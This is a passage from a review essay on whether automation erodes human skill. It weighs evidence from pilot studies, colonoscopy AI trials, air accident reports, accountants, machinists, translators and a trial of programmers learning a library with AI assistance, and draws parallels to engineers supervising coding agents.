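An older experiment better supports the idea that mental skills fade faster than hand control, because the researchers knew how good the pilots were before they stopped flying. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months, and then tested them. Their hand control held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures.

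But the pilots in the 1971 experiment had stopped flying altogether. Casner and colleagues' pilots had averaged about 52 hours a month in the previous year, mostly monitoring automation. The 1971 experiment therefore measured how much people forget when they stop entirely, which is likely more than they forget while supervising. An engineer who reads and approves agents' designs all day is more like Casner and colleagues' pilots.

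### Recent practice and fine control

Other researchers have found that hand control fades as well. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach to a runway by hand, without the flight director. The pilot tries to keep two needles centred, one showing how far the aircraft is to the side of the correct path and the other how far it is above or below. The pilots all worked for one European airline and included captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, according to *Stirring the Pot*, a follow-up study of how they moved the control stick.

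The long-haul pilots kept the needles less well centred. They fly only a few times a month and so get few chances to land by hand. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, which suggests that a long career doesn't protect this skill. An earlier paper, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), also found an effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots.

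Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) likewise linked how well pilots flew manually to how much they had recently flown. They recorded pilots' control movements as well as the aircraft's path, because a skilled pilot can hold a course with a few smooth movements while a less skilled one holds the same course with constant corrections. In Ebbatson's wider research on highly automated aircraft, an examiner judged a significant proportion of pilots to be poor at a demanding manual task.

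These results conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that recent practice made no significant difference to hand control, partly because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as a needle at the end of its scale. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, a long-haul pilot whose needle is usually a little off centre would look worse than a short-haul pilot whose needle stays closer to the centre, but Casner and colleagues would not have counted an error for either pilot.

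Casner and colleagues also had little chance of detecting an effect of practice. Their 16 pilots all flew the same type of aircraft, and only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Comparing those two with the other 14 could detect only a very large difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann's sample was nearly eight times as big and included pilots with very different amounts of recent practice.

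Nobody assigned the pilots in their comparison at random to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the two groups may differ in age or in the aircraft they fly. A 1995 experiment by Veillette, described by Friedrich (2021), has the same weakness. It found that pilots of more and less automated aircraft differed in how they controlled the aircraft by hand, especially when something abnormal happened. But so many comparisons would be unlikely to point the same way if practice had no effect. Fine control probably fades without practice, though usually not enough to cause a serious error on a routine flight.

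### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Medicine has better records of how people performed before the automation arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

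In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that started using an AI tool in late 2021. The tool was on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations from the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 examinations after the tool arrived at each centre, to give the doctors time to adjust. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

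Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. That is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study also reports the change as an odds ratio. In the first period, doctors found adenomas in 226 examinations and none in 569, which gives odds of 0.40. In the second period, they found adenomas in 145 and none in 503, which gives odds of 0.29. The odds ratio is therefore 0.73. Adenomas are more common in men and older people, so a change in the patients could alter the odds even if the doctors were just as good. The patients in the second period were more often men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it.

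Budzyń and colleagues therefore adjusted for each patient's sex, whether the patient was at least 60, and whether alarming symptoms such as bleeding had led to the examination. They also accounted for differences in doctors' usual detection rates. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.89. For patients who originally had a 28.4% chance of a finding, that would lower the chance to about 21.5%. So the differences the researchers could measure don't explain the decline.

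Detection of the most dangerous growths didn't decline. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest change.

Much of the decline also came from a few people. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to fall when measured again.

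### Other explanations for the fall

If 35.5% of the patients in the first period had adenomas and the doctors found them in 80% of those patients, the detection rate would be the recorded 28.4%. The later rate of 22.4% could mean that the same share of patients had adenomas but the doctors found them in only 63% of those patients. It could also mean that the doctors still found them in 80% of the patients who had them, but only 28% had any. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so we can't tell from the detection rate which happened.

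The patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. This freed the centres to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. Doctors with more examinations to do may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

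The 734 examinations done with AI in the second period support this suspicion. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on the days without AI but lower than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same tool raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and doctors had stayed the same, that improvement would have raised the rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI. A change in patients or workload would explain both figures more simply.

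Several studies have found that AI helps less in ordinary clinics than in trials, which would weaken that argument. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in most trials, the doctors who do the comparison examinations without AI may have become less careful because they use AI at other times. That would make AI look more useful than it is. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

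Zhou also finds it unclear whether the examinations done without AI in the second period were chosen at random. Budzyń and colleagues write that the AI switched on and off automatically by date, which would have prevented doctors from saving it for difficult patients. But even random assignment in the second period wouldn't make those patients comparable with patients from before the AI was introduced.

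The Polish study had no comparison with centres that lacked AI in the same months, which could have shown whether detection was falling everywhere that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the fall. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a large study of US veterans' hospitals that did include such a comparison. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't. However, that study measured results with AI available, so it doesn't show whether unaided skill changed.

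The letters published in response to the study mostly discussed what the decline would mean if it were real. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have redirected their skill. If AI reliably marks suspicious spots, a doctor might watch each frame less closely and concentrate on getting the whole lining of the bowel into view. They think this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on, which suggests that the doctors were waiting for its marks.

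Replying to the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their work was meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials "to determine whether this effect is genuine". They had earlier been more confident, telling GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". The position in their reply is easier to defend, given how much else changed that winter.

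Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to get better or worse within a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But it would also be surprising if they had lost their ability to recognise adenomas that quickly. If the fall in detection is real, they may have been searching less carefully, even on days when they knew the AI was off. Snellman's forecasters seem to have regained their lead over the computer guidance in a single winter, and careless searching might be as easy to correct.

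### Later studies of unaided detection

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial covering 13 Norwegian endoscopists and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. This is quicker to measure than the adenoma detection rate, which requires examining the tissue in a laboratory.

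| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas, so the rows can be compared only by how they change. The last Polish figure is from a period when the doctors used the AI on some days, and it covers only the days when it was off.

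After the AI was gone, the experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well as before, with an odds ratio of 0.93 and a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. A decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of what they gained with AI, since their rate ended up 4.4 points higher than it started. But three of them, whose rates were fairly low from the start, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, almost no change.

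Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had time to readjust after they stopped using it. On this view, people search less carefully while they expect help and recover when the help ends. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the examinations without AI came on average about four months after those with it. Another possibility is that a decline went undetected in Norway because the measure did not include polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The inexperienced doctors there were also still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so their improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

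A Japanese study counts against the idea that switching between working with and without AI causes the decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Over three years, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others didn't get significantly better or worse.

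An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. The study also had no group that never used AI, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. If they would have improved by five points without AI but improved by only two with it available, the study would still have reported an improvement, even though AI had slowed their progress.

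The patients may also have differed between the rooms. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in two matched groups of 2,356 patients. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* argues that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. That is plausible, but it also weakens the researchers' own result, because if the matching failed to balance the patients for cancer, it may have failed to balance them for adenomas too.

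Learning with AI might even improve later work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally, once both were working independently. The AI-trained doctors had a detection rate 5.3 points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of their searching. The study included only six doctors, so one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference, even though the margin of error looks small (2.9 to 7.6 points) with 6,000 patients.

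If the result holds up, AI could help trainee endoscopists somewhat as Go programs help professional players, by immediately showing them what they missed. Calafiore reports that the editorial on the US veterans' study raises the opposite possibility, that AI becomes a crutch and hides a trainee's weaknesses until somebody takes it away. A company that measures its junior engineers only while they use coding agents would have the same problem.

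### What a simulator and a before-and-after study each miss

In a simulator, every pilot gets the same route, faults and scoring, so a difference in errors can't come from one pilot having an easier flight. Researchers can also test skills separately that pilots normally use together, for example by removing the flight computer while leaving the other instruments working. But a single session doesn't show how good a pilot was ten years earlier. Pilots also know somebody is watching, and may concentrate harder than they would on a long night flight.

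A before-and-after study of real work can detect a change, but it can't hold everything else constant. The Polish researchers could tell that detection fell, but not whether the cause was weaker recognition, less careful searching or different patients. The Norwegian trial dealt with part of this problem by measuring each doctor three times, though each doctor still saw different patients in each phase.

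A stronger test would combine the two. Researchers could have a group of doctors search the same recorded examinations without AI, assign half of them at random to work with AI for a year, and then test everyone again without AI on new recordings of equal difficulty. If the AI group declined and the other group didn't, changes in patients or workload couldn't explain the decline. Testing the doctors again a few months after the AI was removed would show whether the skill came back. Budzyń and colleagues also call for randomised trials, in which doctors would switch between working with and without AI.

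### Which of these skills resemble design judgement

A pilot keeping two needles centred relies on motor control, and a doctor spotting a small adenoma on a moving video relies mostly on perception. An engineer deciding whether three teams should share a database does neither, so a fall in adenoma detection is weak evidence about her taste, even if AI caused it. It is more relevant to how well she scans a long pull request for something out of place, which also takes careful searching.

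The navigation test is closer to design. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot needs a mental picture of the flight: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." An engineer needs a similar picture of the software, including which team's code reads which tables and what will break if a table changes. She builds it by working on the code, and it goes out of date when agents change the code and she reads only their summaries. Faye reports that Willison has lost his mental model of some of his own applications, which is the same kind of loss.

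The faulty instruments resemble a misleading summary from an AI agent. The pilots noticed that something was wrong but often failed to check another instrument. An engineer would make the same mistake if she found an agent's explanation odd but approved the design anyway. Unlike the pilots, she usually has time to read the code and regain her understanding of it.

But the pilots had a right answer available, on the chart or a working dial, except in the airspeed failure. They had to keep track of a known procedure, not choose between two acceptable routes or predict which would cause trouble in three years. Forecasting how a design will age depends on recognising patterns from years of earlier projects. People may forget the steps of a procedure within four months and still recognise those patterns long afterwards. None of the tests measured preferences either, and a shop owner who hates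 letting customers down would probably still hate it if an agent wrote the code.

Faye's senior engineers became rusty at coding after they moved into management, but they could still judge architecture. The pilots, by contrast, could still handle the controls but lost track of the flight. One explanation is that each group kept the skill it still used. The managers presumably went on discussing designs every week, and many of the pilots still flew by hand with the flight director on, but none of the pilots practised navigating without the computer. If that explanation is right, an engineer who stops writing code may keep her taste as long as she still makes design decisions herself, and begin to lose it once agents make those too.

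## Accident reports and workplace case studies

Accident reports and workplace case studies can show what trained people did when they really had to manage without a machine, or when they had misunderstood one. Researchers using a simulator decide when the automation fails, but accident investigators have to work backwards from the wreckage, and researchers who study a workplace often arrive after the change they want to understand. They can't control the conditions and rarely have a comparison group.

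### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders almost two years later. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, used the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in their *Final Report* (2012).

An airliner measures its speed through Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked this aircraft's probes, and its computers found that the speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust then switched off, as designed. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to respond.

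| Time after the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, and the aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning starts, and the first co-pilot sets full thrust and keeps the nose up |
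| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew could probably have avoided the stall by keeping the nose and engines roughly where they had been, but the cockpit made this harder to see. The pilots got no message that the speed readings disagreed, so they saw only the consequences, such as the autopilot switching off. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and then returned, at times pointing upwards, which may have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling the nose up.

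The stall warning was even more misleading. It went silent when the stall was at its worst, because the computers rejected the readings it depended on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to use the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. Their stall exercises had also been at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the warning was coming. This is closer to a failure to acquire a skill than to deskilling, because they had never been taught it. Automation still played a part, since it did the high-altitude flying from which they might have learned.

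The best evidence of lost skill in the report is an internal Air France review of earlier accidents and incidents, which found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. But the review doesn't show that these two co-pilots had once been better.

BEA also looked at earlier flights that had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. Those crews also often doubted the stall warning or failed to use the correct procedure, but they stayed close to their flight path and landed safely. So poor understanding of the warning can't explain the crash by itself, and this flight differed from the others in its early climb.

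The captain's return is a good example of Bainbridge's point about taking over in an emergency. He had missed the climb, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. He had less than three minutes to work out what had happened.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to Cox, who investigated the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the automation worked "exactly as designed" but the crew misunderstood it.

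The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves. The captain at the controls had 9,684 flight hours but was still training on the 777, which he had flown for only 33.5 hours outside the simulator, according to Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The approach then went wrong in four steps:

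1. The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. But he had already entered 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the autopilot began to climb.
2. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer did so. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
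3. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at exactly the right speed and nearly the right height. But it was descending too fast with its engines idling, so the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They continued.
4. The speed kept falling. The crew tried to climb away when they were less than 100 feet up, which was too late.

The readings at 500 feet looked good because the aircraft was briefly at the right speed as it slowed to a dangerously low one. An engineer can make a similar mistake if she checks that a program passes its tests but doesn't look at how its structure has changed over the last ten releases.

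The captain believed that the autothrottle would always maintain his chosen speed. Lacagnina reports that other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. In an Informa Markets trade magazine, a participant in the investigation writes that even the captain's ground instructor hadn't understood this feature, and that a United Airlines captain still got it wrong four years later. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, told AOPA that the captain's training "may have misled him". The captain had learned a false belief, and he might have kept it however often he flew by hand.

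But the NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that the captain would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more in training. Asiana allowed some manual flying, but its pilots normally left the autopilot on until they were below 1,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*. The NTSB asked the airline to allow more manual flight in a letter, *Safety Recommendation* (2014).

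So lack of practice was probably a more important factor here than on the Air France flight, but it's still unclear whether the captain had lost a skill, because nobody had tested his unaided performance over the years. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides, describes him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". It also notes that he had never flown this kind of approach in a real 777 without the radio beam. He may have become rusty on his previous aircraft, or he may never have learned to fly such approaches well in the 777.

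The Asiana pilot told investigators that he found the landing "very stressful" but couldn't admit this because other pilots at the airline had managed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. If engineers hide similar doubts, a company that relies on them to report a loss of skill may not hear about it.

### Why crashes can't show how common a problem is

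Investigators examined these flights because the aircraft crashed. If 60% of all airline crews rarely flew by hand, investigators would find little manual practice in about 60% of crashes even if practice made no difference. To measure the effect of practice, they would also need to know how often practised and unpractised crews got into similar trouble and landed safely.

The crew's decision to continue at 500 feet, which ended with the plane hitting a seawall, looks much more unusual in an accident report than it was. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's figure that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing, and most of those flights don't crash. Flights that automation saved from a pilot's mistake seldom lead to a detailed report.

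Accident reports are better evidence of how a mistake can develop. In both cases, a misleading display or a hidden mode made the pilots' lack of knowledge more dangerous. This suggests that a software company should not only keep its engineers in practice but also make sure that an agent's summary includes the architectural decisions the agent made and what it was unsure about.

### The accountants who lost their software

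Companies rarely take automation away once it works, so they seldom find out what their staff can still do without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception at a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, a specialised program had handled the accounting for its fixed assets, which are things a business keeps for years, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life, so for a €10,000 machine that lasts five years, they might record an expense of €2,000 a year.

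In 2015 the company replaced this program and its general accounting system with a single new system, which didn't automate fixed-asset calculations. The accountants had to do these themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found they had forgotten some of what they needed to know. They thought they were likely to make mistakes, and accountants can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports. Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the accountants couldn't complete the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients.

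Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, used the case to explain how this can happen without anyone noticing. As people rely on a program, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, stop maintaining their own competence and check its results less carefully. Their skills weaken, which gives them more reason to rely on it. One accountant said that with automation, people "don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

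The organisation becomes complacent too. While the results are correct, managers have no obvious reason to pay for practice or to ask who could do the work by hand. The same could happen with the shop's databases. In the first year, the engineer reads both the agents' code and their summaries. In the second, she is busier and reads only the summaries, which have been reliable. By the third, she finds the code hard to follow, so reading only the summaries seems even more sensible. Each decision is reasonable, and the shop's output may be rising meanwhile.

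The evidence for this circle is fairly thin, though. For the 2018 paper, the researchers conducted 18 interviews with 16 people. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the old program, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the program arrived or while they were using it. Even accountants who had forgotten nothing would have worked more slowly and made more errors, because they were now doing by hand what a program used to do. Some of the accountants may never have learned the manual method.

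The researchers also interviewed the company that sold the old program, which has a commercial interest in the view that customers struggle without it. They later checked their explanation with professional accountants, who found it plausible, but this didn't test whether complacency caused the loss.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite researchers who call pilots' loss of skill a key reason for some air crashes. The Air France and Asiana reports don't support so strong a claim about those two accidents, because the pilots may never have learned much of what they lacked.

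Other studies of business software have found different amounts of skill loss. In their review of earlier work, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe one study that found no deskilling among users of a system for running a company's operations. In another, employees knew less about the task but more about the software, which made up for the loss. That may be a good trade as long as they keep using the software. An engineer could similarly become very good at directing agents while getting worse at judging the databases those agents design.

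### Braverman, Noble and the machinists

The accountants' managers don't seem to have intended anyone to lose a skill, but sociologists of work have long debated cases where managers did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues prefer the term "skill erosion" because "deskilling" can also mean a deliberate strategy of giving work to cheaper, less-skilled staff to save money and gain control. That meaning comes from Harry Braverman's book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

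Braverman argued that a craft worker both plans a job and carries it out, which gives the worker a lot of power. Only the worker knows how long the job should take, and few other people can do it. Managers can reduce this power by moving the planning into an office and leaving everyone else to follow instructions. Machines make this easier because managers can build the instructions into them.

*Forces of Production* (1984), by the historian David Noble, examines the automation of machine tools, which cut metal into parts. American engineers developed two methods after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made a part once while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers in an office described the cuts in numbers, and the machine followed their instructions from a tape. Industry largely chose numerical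 control. Noble argued that this was partly because managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists.

There was also a good technical reason. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the early development, wanted complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand, so a machinist couldn't easily record the movements. This makes it hard to tell how much the desire for control mattered. Later machine tools had their own computers, and a machinist could write or correct programs on the factory floor. Some factories let machinists do this, while others kept programming in the office. Two machinists could therefore use the same equipment and have very different opportunities to exercise judgement.

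Factories also couldn't move all the judgement into an office. Tools wear down, metal varies and programs contain mistakes, so somebody at the machine still had to notice when a cut was going wrong. This is a problem for Paxton's division of engineering into taste, judgement and execution, because some of the judgement happens during execution. A person who hands over all of the execution may unintentionally hand over some of the judgement too.

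Braverman's critics questioned whether deskilling was the general trend. In the 1980s, the sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the evidence and found that skills had risen in some jobs and fallen in others, with no clear decline overall. Paul Attewell objected to drawing conclusions about the whole economy from case studies of declining crafts, since new skilled jobs may appear elsewhere. Studying only declining crafts creates the same selection problem as studying only air crashes.

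Both sides can be right about the same factory, because average skill can stay the same while individual jobs become less skilled. If ten machinists do work at skill level 8 out of 10 and ten labourers do work at level 2, the average is 5. If new machines then replace the labourers and reduce the machinists' work to level 5, the average is still 5, although every remaining worker has a less skilled job. A survey of software companies could similarly show that the average engineer's job needs as much skill as ever, even if experienced engineers' work is becoming less skilled.

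Spenner also distinguished between how complex a job is and how much freedom the worker has to make decisions. The two can move in opposite directions. An engineer who supervises 30 agents has a more complex job than one who writes a single program, but her judgement may have less influence over the result if she can only approve what the agents propose.

Part of this is up to her managers. With the same model, they could have her choose the database structure before the agents start or show her a summary after they finish. Competition limits their choice, since a shop that waits for its engineer may lose customers to one that doesn't. In Braverman's factories, planning moved from some people to others. But if the shop lets agents do the planning as well, there may be no group of planners who still understand the system.

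### Translators who correct machines

Translators had begun to move from producing translations to checking a machine's before large language models became common. In machine-translation post-editing, a program writes the first draft and a translator corrects it. In *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper for a workshop held in June, Nakul Rajpal of Northeastern University argues that freelance programmers and writers are now going through the same change.

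Post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft translation, used to be a minor part of the translation industry and is now central to it, according to a 2024 interview study by Nitzke and colleagues that Rajpal cites. Clients usually pay less for it than for translating from scratch because they see the draft as work a machine has already done. But finding and fixing a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can take more care than writing a new one.

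Whether the translator earns less depends on how much time the draft saves. Suppose she earns 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, or $40 an hour. If post-editing pays 6 cents a word and she can check 800 words an hour, she earns $48. If hidden errors slow her to 500 words, she earns $30. The lower rate doesn't necessarily leave her worse off, but she earns less when she checks slowly, so she has little reason to rewrite a sentence that is accurate but clumsy. Her sense of style may be as good as ever but affect the text less, just as an engineer in a hurry may approve a design that merely works.

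Rajpal expects the translator's skill to decline as well, because freelancers learn mainly through paid work, and correcting a machine's errors leaves them less time to write. The prediction is reasonable, but his position paper reports no measurements of skill, and the studies it describes are mostly about jobs, prices and how people use AI. A better test would have translators work without a machine draft before and after several years of post-editing, and compare them with colleagues who had continued to translate from scratch.

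The evidence on earnings is stronger. Rajpal reports that Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI lost both contracts and income. Experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the others and may have done worse. This counts somewhat against Paxton's argument that judgement becomes more valuable as execution gets cheaper. But a high rating on a freelancing site may reflect prompt delivery and politeness as much as judgement, and the study covers only the technology's early effects.

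Pay may also be a poor guide to how much judgement a job needs. Rajpal cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people paid workers less if they used AI, even when the work was equally good. If clients think that checking is easy, they may pay little for it even when it prevents expensive mistakes. A company that set salaries on that assumption could lose the engineers best at catching bad designs.

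Rajpal calls correction work a trap, because better models will need less of it. Someone who has spent years repairing drafts may then have neither the old craft nor a new one. This prediction is uncertain, since clients may still want a person to answer for a contract or a medical leaflet, and a translator can also learn from a good draft. Rajpal asks whether clients and freelancing platforms could design checking work so that people keep learning from it. He thinks employed engineers are better protected than freelancers, because they have colleagues who review their code and employers who pay for training. Many programmers also report moving from writing to checking, but their employers, unlike most of a freelancer's clients, have some reason to care what skills they will have in five years.

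## Experiments and surveys on programmers' own skills

Most recent experiments on programmers test whether people learn less about new material when AI helps them. There is much less evidence on whether experienced developers lose skills they already had.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A library is ready-made code that other programs can call. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as serving one customer while it waits for another's payment to clear.

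After a short warm-up, the participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. The participants knew that a quiz would follow, but Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could.

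Neither group could use AI in the quiz, which had 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but it was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which matches the chart in Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

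The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them themselves were practising what the quiz tested.

The AI users' scores varied a lot with how they used the assistant:

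| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
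| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may ask better questions, so this gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The 69% is slightly above the average for everyone who worked without AI, but the best twelve people in that group probably scored well above that average. So even the AI users who did well may have learned less than they would have without AI.

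Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as "mostly junior" in its summary. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though only four people had coded for three years or less. Experienced engineers, who have to keep learning new tools, can therefore also fail to acquire a skill. The trial didn't test whether participants lost anything they already knew.

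The study also covered only one library, and participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks. The group without AI may have started slightly ahead, because six of them had full marks on an earlier check of related knowledge, compared with three of the AI users. However, adjusting for people's speed on the warm-up hardly changed the result.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because writing a question to a chat assistant requires some thought about the problem. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, in their own study of code comprehension, describe an experiment with 54 students that supports this. Students who built a website with a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their code than students who used a chatbot.

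### Understanding code that AI has just written

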